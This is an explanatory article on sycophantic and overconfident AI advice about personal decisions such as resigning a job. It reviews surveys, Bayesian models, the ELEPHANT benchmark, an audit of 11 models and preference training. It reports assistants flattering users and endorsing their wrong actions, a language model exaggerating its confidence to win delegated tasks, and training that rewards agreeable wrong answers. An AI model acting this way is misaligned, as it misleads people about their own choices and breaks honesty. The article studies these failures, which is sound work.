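# Sycophantic and overconfident AI advice, and what it does to personal decisions

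## What sycophancy and overreliance are

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to write fluent replies from enormous amounts of text. People use them to draft, study and look things up, and also to get advice about their health, money, work, family and love lives. Researchers are concerned about two faults in that advice. An assistant may agree with a person when the facts give it no reason to, which researchers call sycophancy, and it may sound more confident than the evidence justifies. Either fault can lead to overreliance, where a person gives the advice more weight than it deserves or lets the assistant make a choice that was theirs to make.

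Suppose a woman has a permanent job in an insurer's accounts department and has been unhappy there for two years. She has saved $18,000 and would like to repair furniture for a living. Before she consults anyone, she is already inclined to leave (her "leaning"). She tells an AI assistant that she thinks she is ready and asks whether she should resign.

The assistant might reply that she has obviously thought hard about this, that leaving takes courage, and that resigning sounds right. This is an affirmation, a reply that endorses the view she already held. It gives her nothing new to consider before she resigns.

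It might instead tell her to stay another year, double her savings and then go. That isn't flattery, because it goes against her leaning. But the advice depends on a trade-off between a year of her life and more savings, and she took no part in making that trade-off, so she can only comply or refuse.

Or the assistant might point out that her savings cover about six months of ordinary spending, ask whether she dislikes the work or only the department, and mention that she could try the repairs at weekends or request unpaid leave before giving up her salary. She still has to find out the facts, decide how much security matters to her, and choose. This reply is the most tiring of the three, and someone who has spent two years going over the question may find it no help.

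The three replies differ in how much of the decision they leave to her. The third is not always the best, and either of the others could be excellent advice.

### The forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user more than the facts or the merits of the case warrant. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers broadly share this idea but measure different things. Some count agreement with false statements. Others count endorsements of what a user did in a quarrel, support for a user's existing political views, or failures to question how a user has described a situation. An assistant could pass one of these tests and fail another, so a single "sycophancy rate" means little unless the reader knows which behavior was counted.

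The resignation case can illustrate all the main forms of sycophancy. Suppose the woman writes that her $18,000 will last eight months at $3,000 a month, when it will last six. An assistant that builds her a plan on eight months has agreed with a false claim. If it correctly answers six, but apologises and adopts her figure when she insists on eight, it has given up a right answer under challenge. Nobody disputes that these are errors, because the arithmetic is easy to check.

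Endorsing an action is harder to judge. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a report by the company that develops Claude, gives the example of an assistant telling a user that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". For some people it would be, but the assistant has heard only a little of one side of the story. A useful check is to imagine the same user, with the same savings and manager, writing that she is inclined to stay. If the assistant would then have praised her prudence, its endorsement of quitting followed her leaning and had little to do with her circumstances.

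An assistant can also accept a user's framing without endorsing anything. If a user asks how to tell her manager that he has held her back, it may draft a tactful letter without asking whether he has. Every sentence in that reply could be true. Flattery is more praise than the person or her work merits, such as telling her that she has rare self-knowledge or that most people never get this far. It can accompany any of the other forms and even soften a disagreement.

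The definition depends on whether agreement is *warranted*, which is a recurring difficulty in research on personal advice because there is no agreed way to tell for a decision like hers. Experimenters therefore tend to leave that condition out. Ibrahim and colleagues compare a chatbot that actively affirms a user's views and reasoning with a neutral one, instructed to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The comparison is clean, but it measures the effect of affirmation in general, including affirmation of users who were presumably right.

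### Overreliance when there is no answer key

Overreliance is following or deferring to advice more than its reliability, or the kind of question, justifies. Researchers can test fairly easily whether people rely on advice more than its reliability justifies. They give people problems with known answers, have an assistant give wrong advice on some, and count how often people follow it. The same design can measure how often people reject correct advice. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research on reliance has used this approach, on tasks such as coding and factual questions.

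The question "Should I leave him?" does not fit the design. Cheng and colleagues note that such questions have no universally agreed answer, that the asker's circumstances keep changing, that the information is always incomplete, and that the answer depends on what the asker values. Waiting for the outcome doesn't solve this. A woman who leaves her husband and is content two years later never observes the marriage she would otherwise have had, and leaving may have changed the standard by which she judges the decision. Both problems also apply to the resignation.

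Researchers therefore look at whether a person asks the assistant for material to use in reaching her own view or asks it for the view itself. Cheng and colleagues call an assistant in the second role an "oracle", and oracle use here means asking an assistant to supply the interpretation, verdict, decision or wording on a subjective personal matter. In one of their examples, a person who wants a plan for this evening is asking for a decision, while a person who wants some options keeps the decision. They built a typology on this distinction and applied it to records of real conversations.

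Studying the process makes the question answerable but limits what the answer can show. A request for a verdict does not prove that the user followed it. The woman might ask "should I resign?", read the answer and do the opposite, while another user might ask only for options and then take the first one. A count of oracle use also doesn't show whether anybody ended up worse off, and Cheng and colleagues state that they do not directly measure the risks to autonomy, competence and relationships that prompted their work. The count measures how much of the deciding people offer to hand over, which is a precondition of the harm.

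### Two routes by which advice displaces a decision

Advice can displace a person's own decision by agreement or by authority.

People often consult someone because they are unsure, and consulting helps partly because the other person may object. If a woman is leaning towards quitting her job, a friend might ask about her savings, or remember that she said the same things about her last job. If her plan survives those objections, she has better grounds for it, and if it doesn't, she has saved herself some trouble. An assistant that simply affirms her leaning removes this test while leaving her with the impression that she got a second opinion. The choice is still hers in the sense that it matches what she wanted at the outset, but she never examined it.

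Authority works differently because it doesn't require her to be leaning towards an answer already. She might arrive undecided, or inclined the other way, and adopt the assistant's conclusion without using her own judgement, largely because the assistant sounds confident. Cheng and colleagues note that language models rarely ask clarifying questions, and that when a question leaves out something important, they tend to fill the gap and commit to an answer. A person who has described her working life in two sentences then receives a definite recommendation that seems tailored to her, with no sign of how much the assistant had to assume.

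The distinction between sycophancy and overreliance matters because fixing one can worsen the other. An assistant that disagrees more readily gives the woman reason to re-examine her leaning. But if it firmly instructs her to stay put, it has gone from repeating her view to telling her what to do. An assistant that never commits to anything avoids both problems, but it would be useless to someone who needs to know whether six months of savings is thin.

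These routes often combine. The woman's leaning affects what she mentions in her question and what she leaves out. Training has rewarded the assistant for giving answers people like, so it fills the gaps with assumptions that favour her leaning and presents the result as a finding. She hears her own preference as if it were an expert's conclusion, and has less reason to doubt it than she would plain flattery or a stranger's bare opinion. Anthropic treats this combination, an overconfident verdict on a one-sided account, as a case of sycophancy in its own right. One example is telling a user that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them.

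Cheng and colleagues contrast chatbots with older ways of settling a hard choice, such as coins and tarot cards, which aren't influenced by what the asker hopes for and offer no reasons. They cite research in which people's feelings about a coin toss reflected what they already preferred, and they argue that oracles help most by giving people something to react to. The woman could use a chatbot's verdict the same way. If it tells her to stay and she feels disappointed, she has learned something about what she wants. But a chatbot also supplies arguments, and it is easy to start assessing them and overlook the disappointment.

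### When delegating a choice is reasonable

Delegating decisions is still reasonable in general. People hand decisions to doctors, mechanics and spouses all the time, and a person who insisted on working out everything alone would live badly. Cheng and colleagues also credit the old oracles with letting people share the burden of deciding and eventually act.

Delegating a question is most reasonable when the adviser knows more and somebody could check the answer. The woman loses nothing of her own by letting a reliable source settle how much notice she must give, what happens to her pension, or how long her money will last. Delegation is also reasonable once she has chosen her goals and wants only a way to reach them. If she has decided to leave by spring with at least $20,000, an assistant can draw up the budget. Delegating small, easily reversed choices, such as what to cook or which evening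 class to try first, saves time, and a poor answer does little harm.

Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Without AI, these users may have no adviser at all, and advice that would be a bad substitute for a lawyer can still be better than guessing.

The case weakens when the answer depends on what the person cares about and the choice is hard to undo. The assistant does not know better than this woman whether a year of insecurity is worth it to her. She may not know yet herself, and working through the decision is one of the ways she would find out. Deferring to another person still seems sensible in some cases, since a sister who has watched her for fifteen years might know better than she does what will make her miserable. But the sister's authority comes from those fifteen years, and an assistant usually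 has little to go on beyond what the woman chose to type.

### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for advice or emotional support vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 49 per cent of whom used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024. One in five adults had sought medical advice from a chatbot, and one in ten, or about a fifth of chatbot users, had sought emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), based on the same survey, reports that the share seeking emotional support was twice as high among adults under 30. In Britain, Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK* reports that 31 per cent of regular users have used these systems for personal and emotional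 support, such as talking through problems. This figure is not comparable with Pew's one in ten because it covers only regular users, not all adults.

Survey questions about "emotional support" may miss the woman with the resignation letter, who could well think of hers as a career question. A May 2026 survey by Rainie and Husser (2026), *The Rise of AI Companions*, comes closer. They found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet also use AI for emotional or social purposes, and they questioned 1,000 of these people in detail. Of that group, 39 per cent had used AI to explore how to think about their career or education, 41 per cent about major financial questions, and 31 per cent about major family matters, such as whether to have children or where to live, according to a summary of the results, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise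 of AI Companions’*. Together, these figures imply that at least one internet-using adult in ten has taken a career or education question to a chatbot. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers asked only the 27 per cent.

Usage records give much smaller percentages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025, and placed only 1.9 per cent under relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic searched roughly 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 for people asking what they should do in their own lives. About 6 per cent qualified. Of those, 27 per cent were about health, the largest topic, and 26 per cent were about career, the next largest.

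The surveys and the records are consistent. A man who asks once about his marriage and five hundred times about spreadsheets counts fully in a survey of people, but hardly affects the totals in a log of messages. ChatGPT was also handling about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, by Chatterji and colleagues' count, so even 1.9 per cent comes to around 50 million a day. That category probably leaves out most questions about jobs and money.

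In Rainie and Husser's sample, 59 per cent found AI very or moderately helpful for making personal decisions, and 35 per cent said that it sometimes seemed to agree with them too much. The heaviest users were the most likely to report both. Among them, 76 per cent found it helpful, compared with 30 per cent of the lightest users, and 39 per cent had noticed too much agreement, compared with 23 per cent. Noticing this evidently hasn't put the heaviest users off, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether it makes anyone more careful.

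## What an over-agreeable adviser does to a rational listener

The heaviest users in Rainie and Husser's survey may have been consistent in finding AI both helpful and too agreeable. Approval from someone who approves too easily is weak evidence, but a listener who knows how weak it is can use it safely. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence, lets the listener calculate how weak it is.

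### What an approval is worth

The rule is simplest in odds. A plan that is as likely to be good as bad has odds of 1 to 1, and a plan with an 80 per cent chance of being good has odds of 4 to 1. When an adviser approves the plan, the listener multiplies:

odds after approval = odds before × (chance of approval if the plan is good ÷ chance of approval if the plan is bad)

An adviser who approves nearly every good plan therefore tells her almost nothing if they approve nearly every bad plan too.

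Suppose the woman with the insurance job has no idea whether her plan to resign is good, so she starts at odds of 1 to 1. An honest adviser approves 80 per cent of good plans and 20 per cent of bad ones. Its approval is four times as likely if her plan is good, so it raises her odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. A sycophantic adviser approves 95 per cent of good plans and 85 per cent of bad ones. Its approval is only about 1.12 times as likely if her plan is good, so it raises the probability to about 53 per cent.

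If she mistakes the sycophant for an honest adviser, she will be 80 per cent confident in her plan when she should be 53 per cent confident. If she then gets two more approvals and treats all three as honest and independent, she will multiply her odds by 4 three times, reach 64 to 1, and be 98 per cent confident. Three independent approvals from sycophants would justify about 58 per cent confidence.

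Even 58 is high if all three answers come from the same assistant. Someone who asks the same question three times, with the same one-sided account, may be getting the first answer again, in which case she should still be at 53. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates a related problem, in which people pass on an AI-derived report without adding new evidence. The language models that gave less weight to these repeats drifted less.

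An objection from the sycophant is much more informative than an approval. This adviser objects to 5 per cent of good plans and 15 per cent of bad ones, so an objection should lower her belief that a plan is good to 25 per cent, nearly as far as the honest adviser's objection would (20 per cent). But the sycophant objects to only about one plan in ten.

Whether overconfidence changes her decision depends on how sure she needs to be. If she needs only better than even odds, she resigns after one approval, whether it leaves her 53 or 80 per cent sure. But resigning is hard to undo, so she might reasonably want to be 70 per cent sure. She would then resign if she mistook the sycophant for an honest adviser, and stay if she discounted its approval correctly.

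### Examples chosen to fit the user's view

Assistants usually give more than approval. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a chatbot that responds to a user's hypothesis with an example. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and draws its example from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws its example as if the hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and treats every example as unbiased.

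In an example with invented numbers, the woman wonders whether most people who set up as furniture repairers make a living. If most do, 80 per cent of the stories about them are success stories, and if most don't, 20 per cent are. She is 60 per cent confident that most do, but in fact most don't.

1. She tells the chatbot a hypothesis. In the model, users voice hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, so there is a 60 per cent chance that she says most repairers make a living and a 40 per cent chance that she says most don't.
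2. The chatbot picks a story to fit. Taking both possibilities together, the chance of a success story is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56 per cent.
3. She updates as if the story were a random one. A success story raises her confidence that most make a living to 86 per cent, and a failure story lowers it to 27 per cent.
4. Her average belief afterwards is 0.56 × 86 + 0.44 × 27, which is 60 per cent.

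On average, her belief in the false hypothesis stayed at 60 per cent, because the chatbot's choice depended only on what she had told it and not on the truth about furniture repairers. An unbiased chatbot would have given her a success story 20 per cent of the time, and her average belief would have fallen to 39 per cent.

Batista and Griffiths prove in general that the average belief across many such users stays the same however long they talk. But each story moves an individual user's belief one way or the other. Her new belief affects what she says next, and the next story tends to agree with it, so over many rounds she settles on one hypothesis. In this example, about 60 per cent of users would end up nearly certain that most repairers make a living and about 40 per cent nearly certain that most don't, even if every story they heard was genuine. Those shares would be the same if the truth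 were reversed.

The assumption that people voice hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs seems too generous, because someone who leans towards a hypothesis probably states it every time. The chatbot then supplies the evidence she would see if she were right. In the example, her average confidence in the false hypothesis rises from 60 to 74 per cent after one story.

### The rule-discovery experiment

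Batista and Griffiths tested their account with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. They recruited 557 people online, showed them the sequence 2-4-6, and asked them to find the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. A natural guess is narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", and a person who sees only sequences like 8-10-12 will never find out that this guess is wrong.

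In each of three rounds, participants gave their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. Each participant used one of five versions of the chatbot.

| Version | How it chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
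| Rule disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction on sequences, but told to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Rule confirming | Even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | No instruction on sequences or on validation | 5.9% |

Between the first and last rounds, participants' confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with random sequences. Most people in the random group never found the rule either, but they at least learned that their guess was wrong.

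The confidence results are firmer than the discovery results. The gap in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could easily be due to chance, and the gap between the default and disconfirming ones only just passed a one-sided test. The fivefold gap between default and random is clear, although it comes from an exploratory comparison. Drop-out was also uneven, with 16 per cent of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of the confirming group. If those who left were the most confused, the 29.5 per cent discovery rate overstates how well random sequences work. But counting another 16 per cent of that group as failures would still leave a rate of about 25 per cent.

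The default chatbot's result is the most troubling because it behaved like the confirming version without being told to agree with anyone. The reason is less clear. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training may have rewarded agreement, but also that a chatbot may treat a stated guess as a request for help checking it. They acknowledge that the puzzle is abstract and the stakes are low. The median participant finished in under six minutes, and no one had already spent years thinking about the question.

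### A hundred rounds with a sycophantic chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask how much a chatbot's agreement could change someone's beliefs over a long conversation. They were responding to reports of people who had become convinced of outlandish things after weeks of talking to a chatbot. Their model concerns one factual question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the user's belief starts at 50 per cent. In each round, she states an opinion in proportion to her belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one, and the user updates her belief.

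The researchers set how often the chatbot replies sycophantically, choosing whatever will most support the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random. They tried rates from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate, and counted how many users ever became 99 per cent confident of the falsehood. Each reply is weak evidence, multiplying the odds by only 1.5, but twelve more replies on one side than on the other are enough to reach 99 per cent.

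The first user in the model is naive, meaning that she reasons perfectly but assumes the chatbot is impartial. She almost never became convinced of the falsehood when the chatbot really was impartial. When it could invent evidence to please her, she became convinced more often at every rate of sycophancy above zero, including 10 per cent, and about half the time when every reply was sycophantic. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of her opinion, also misled some users, but fewer, so in the model agreement adds to the harm done by invention alone.

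The researchers then restricted the sycophant to true statements, which reduced the spirals but did not end them. In their model, the chatbot can still flatter the user by choosing which of two true facts to report. If she voices the false opinion, an impartial report would support it 40 per cent of the time, but at least one of the two facts supports it 64 per cent of the time, and the chatbot reports that one. If she voices the true opinion, the chatbot reports a fact against it only when both facts point that way, which happens 16 per cent of the time. These effects cancel out when she is 50 per cent confident of the falsehood. Once she is more than about 71 per cent confident of it, most of the facts she hears will support it, and an early run of three such facts would be enough to get her there.

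The simulated user also hears from nobody else and never tests anything for herself. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical model of the same loop, includes outside evidence and finds that, if strong enough, it can overcome the feedback and reverse a distorted belief. A few weekends spent repairing furniture for paying customers might provide such evidence.

### Whether knowing about sycophancy protects the user

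Chandra and colleagues next simulated an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate of sycophancy as equally likely, and learns about the chatbot and the question together. Spirals became much rarer at every rate, although with the inventing chatbot they stayed above the impartial baseline for rates from 10 to 50 per cent. At higher rates they declined because constant agreement is easy to spot, so the user stopped learning anything and her confidence stayed near 50 per cent. The truthful sycophant did more damage to the informed user than the inventing one did, probably because selective truths are harder to detect statistically.

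The researchers compare this with a prosecutor who can raise a judge's conviction rate by choosing what to investigate, even though the judge knows the strategy. The comparison is fair, but the informed user can only be misled so often. If she starts at even odds and her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, she can reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood at most about one time in a hundred, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she thought possible. If it happened more often, 99 per cent would be too confident. The frequent spirals in the model therefore happen to the naive user, who reasons ideally from false assumptions about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase matters when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

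A listener who discounts approval correctly is not misled on average, and she is no worse off than with no adviser at all. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) restates the classical reason, that she can always ignore the message and do what she would have done anyway. But she may still be much worse off than with an honest adviser. In the approval example, she will judge 80 per cent of plans correctly if she follows the honest adviser's verdicts, but only 55 per cent with the sycophant. She cannot make up the difference by being more careful, because the sycophant's verdicts lack the information she would need.

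Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, measured a loss of this kind. In their game, an AI agent reports how confident it is about a task and earns a fee if the user hands the task over. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because the agent would gain by exaggerating if the user believed its reports. They also put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that such reporting destroys 68 per cent of what the user could gain by delegating, and that 71 per cent of this loss comes from missing information, which even a fully sophisticated user can't recover. These percentages don't carry over to personal advice, where an assistant usually earns no fee for each verdict, but the distinction between being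 fooled and being uninformed still applies.

Real people may not discount sycophantic advice much. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots and mostly did not notice the difference. One participant who did worse with the sycophantic version blamed their own questions. This supports assuming a naive user, at least for people who have not been warned.

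A warning did not clearly help either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner made them trust the chatbot slightly less, but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. An ideal listener who trusts a source less also gives less weight to what it has already told her. These participants apparently didn't, or did so too little to detect. Because the shifts in trust were small and the results leave room for a modest reduction in how right people felt, the study is better evidence against a strong protective effect than against any effect at all. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work partly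 by making people feel understood. The warnings did not change that feeling, and neither Bayesian model includes it.

### Advice that comes with reasons

The models also simplify the advice itself. Approval alone is only as useful as the adviser is reliable, but a reason can be useful whoever gives it. If an assistant tells the woman that her savings will last six months, she can check the arithmetic, whether or not the assistant was trying to please her.

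Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, give several reasons why a biased adviser who offers considerations might still improve a decision. People tend to overlook arguments against what they already favour, so one such argument may count for more than several familiar ones in favour. Suppose an assistant gives the woman three arguments for resigning and one against. She had already thought of the three, so they shouldn't change her belief. If the fourth is new and is twice as likely to be true of bad plans as of good ones, her belief that resigning is a good plan should fall from 50 to 33 per cent. A little validation may also make an unwelcome point easier to accept, and people may have learned to discount an assistant's enthusiasm as they do an advertisement's. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a measurably sycophantic chatbot moved choices away from people's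 leanings on average, which fits this account.

Both Bayesian models also assume that the user is right or wrong about some fact, such as how long the money will last or how many repairers make a living. They don't cover how much a year of insecurity matters to this woman, so they can't measure the loss if an assistant's agreement stops her from examining that preference.

### What the models predict for experiments

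If people update their beliefs as in the approval example, the same approval will move them less once they know how freely the adviser gives it, and an objection from a known flatterer will move them a lot. If a warning changes what they think of the adviser but not what they conclude, they are not updating this way.

Batista and Griffiths's model predicts that confidence will rise without any gain in accuracy. It also predicts that people who lean in opposite directions will grow surer and move apart, while the group average hardly changes. To detect this divergence, an experimenter has to record each person's leaning before the conversation. In the model, the damage comes from the choice of examples, so a dry chatbot that picks only confirming cases should mislead people as much as a gushing one that picks the same cases.

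In the model of Chandra and colleagues, the harm builds up round by round, so a single short conversation should rarely make anyone certain of a falsehood. A study that found no effect after ten minutes would be weak evidence about the effect of ten weeks of use. More sycophancy should always do more harm to users who assume that the chatbot is impartial. If users know it may be sycophantic, a chatbot that invents evidence should do the most harm at intermediate rates of sycophancy, where its agreement is harder to spot.

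Conlon and Schwardmann's account predicts that people who lean in opposite directions will move closer together, rather than further apart, if the replies contain points they had missed. A more sycophantic chatbot should weaken that effect by leaving out more of those points. Which outcome occurs in a given experiment probably depends on how much of the advice is new to the people receiving it.

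## Tests of how often assistants agree with users, and why they do

Chandra and colleagues chose how sycophantic the chatbot would be in their simulations. Researchers measure sycophancy in real assistants by asking them large sets of questions, classifying the replies, and comparing those replies with advice people gave on the same questions. Some have also examined the training that may cause assistants to agree with users.

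### The audit of 11 models

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how often 11 AI models endorsed something a user had done or was considering. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and seven downloadable models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The researchers tested them on three sets of questions and statements, 11,587 in total.

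| Set | Items | People who endorsed the action | Models that endorsed it, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions asking for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
| Statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | no figure given | 47% |

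The paper's main finding, that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, is easy to misread. On the general advice questions, the average gap was 48, which appears to mean percentage points. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the paper's chart as showing models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate. The average model would therefore have endorsed about 87 per cent of actions, more than twice the human rate of about 39 per cent. A relative increase of 48 per cent would put the models at only about 58 per cent. The 49 in the main finding is also close to the simple average of 48, 51 and 47, three results with different baselines.

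A separate language model classified the replies, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of human raters. They counted only explicit verdicts, so a reply that just listed things to consider would be excluded. Telling the woman with the insurance job that resigning was the right move would count as an endorsement, and telling her it was a mistake would count as a rejection.

The median model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so most replies were left out of the 87 and 47 per cent endorsement rates. Across all replies, a typical model explicitly endorsed the user's action about a quarter of the time on the advice questions and about a tenth of the time on the harmful statements. These rates are much lower, though they are rough because they combine medians with averages.

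The remaining replies are not necessarily harmless. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that an assistant can endorse a plan implicitly by offering suggestions without pushback. They report similar results when they include implicit endorsements. They later found that replies they had meant to be neutral often came across as approval.

The human rate of 39 per cent comes from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, according to the preprint. These advisers have no relationship with the asker to protect, and their readers may like them to be blunt. A close friend might endorse far more of what she hears. The audit therefore shows that the models were more agreeable than columnists and popular Reddit commenters, but not that they were more agreeable than whoever the user would otherwise have asked.

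### What a forum verdict can stand for

The second set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. A reader replied that the missing bins were deliberate and that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the writer they were not at fault and called their intention to clean up "commendable". This example comes from *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers.

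A forum verdict is a reasonable stand-in for what outsiders think after hearing the same story as the assistant. The writer would probably like to be told they were right, so if most readers blame them anyway, the case against them is probably strong.

But Reddit's voters have their own norms. The *Science* team got similar results using the judgements of paid online workers, which makes it less likely that Reddit's peculiarities explain the findings. Both groups, though, were strangers who knew nothing about the relationship beyond what was in the post. Some research also suggests that the forum excuses people too readily, while other commentators find it too harsh.

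Forum users also vote only on who is to blame. They might reasonably tell the woman that she had treated her manager unfairly, but their votes could not show whether a year of insecurity would be worth it to her. The 51 per cent is therefore indirect evidence at best about decisions like hers.

The forum had found every poster in this set at fault, so a model could err only by being too lenient. An assistant that decided by tossing a coin would clear half of them without favouring anyone. To tell sycophancy from poor judgement, researchers also need posts from people the forum had cleared.

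The earlier paper included both, with 2,000 posts of each kind. When eight models had to give a one-word verdict, they cleared 44 per cent of the people the forum had blamed and blamed 25 per cent of those it had cleared. Their mistakes therefore did favour the user on average. But individual models differed greatly:

- GPT-4o cleared 52 per cent of the people the forum had blamed, and blamed only 5 per cent of those it had cleared.
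- Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared only 18 per cent of the blamed, but blamed 47 per cent of the cleared.

Gemini would score best on a test that penalised only leniency, but it was also the model most likely to condemn someone who readers thought had done nothing wrong. A low sycophancy score therefore doesn't necessarily mean good judgement.

The models' verdicts were also more lenient towards people who mentioned a husband or boyfriend than towards people who mentioned a wife or girlfriend, which exaggerated a bias already present in the forum's verdicts.

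### Five ways of protecting the user's self-image

*Social Sycophancy* introduced a benchmark, or standard test, called ELEPHANT. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others. An adviser can protect someone's face by approving of them, or by avoiding imposing on them or correcting them. Cheng and colleagues call it social sycophancy when an assistant does either to excess.

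ELEPHANT measures five behaviors, one of which is telling people they were not at fault when the forum had blamed them. The researchers measured the other four on the same 3,027 advice questions they later used in the *Science* audit.

| Behavior | Average of eight models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedging, or suggesting instead of telling | 87% | 20% |
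| Recommending only reflection or coping, with no change to the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

The last behavior is probably the most important for personal decisions. In one example, a longboarder who had fallen badly and nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence, while a human adviser replied that the fear was normal and useful. If the woman asked how to find the courage to resign, an assistant could make the same mistake by treating her hesitation as a lack of courage, when it might be a sensible response to having six months of savings. People also accepted the asker's assumptions 60 per cent of the time, and those assumptions were presumably often sound.

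Counting hedged language as sycophancy is harder to defend, because an adviser who has read two sentences about somebody's life ought to hedge. An assistant that flatly told the woman to resign would score better on this measure, although it would be more likely to take the decision away from her. Cheng and colleagues warn that replacing indirect advice with confident advice could backfire when the advice is wrong. ELEPHANT's overall score therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of how far an assistant leaves people free to decide.

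The scores also depend on the labels, most of which came from GPT-4o. Three human annotators checked 750 examples, and GPT-4o's labels matched their majority view more than 83 per cent of the time on every measure. That is accurate enough to establish gaps this large, but labelling errors could hide small differences between models.

Models that do well on one kind of test may do badly on another. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of the eight models on ELEPHANT, but Cheng and colleagues note that it ranked as the most sycophantic in an earlier study of agreement with checkable claims. GPT-4o's position was also reversed. A company could therefore train an assistant to stick to correct arithmetic when users disagree, and the assistant could still endorse whatever a user did in a quarrel.

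A later version of the benchmark avoids some of the difficulty with forum verdicts by giving a model the same conflict twice, once from each party's side, and checking whether it tells both that they are not in the wrong. Across 11 models, the models did this in 48 per cent of cases. Some quarrels are nobody's fault, however, so clearing both parties could sometimes be right.

### How training can reward agreement

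Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text and then on examples of good answers. Most then use preference training, which pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. It usually works as follows:

1. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Some developers now also use choices made by another AI model.
2. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score.
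3. The assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and the probability rises as A's lead grows.

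Suppose the woman insists that her $18,000 will last eight months, when it will last six. Answer A agrees with her, answer B corrects her, and the two are otherwise equally good. In this invented example, raters' choices imply that agreeing adds 1.0 to an answer's score and being correct adds 0.8. A scores 0.2 higher, so the formula gives it a 55 per cent chance of being preferred.

Nearly half of the raters' choices would favour the correct answer over A, the agreeable wrong one. But the reward model gives A the higher score every time. If the developer trains the assistant only to maximise this score, it will learn to give the agreeable wrong answer every time.

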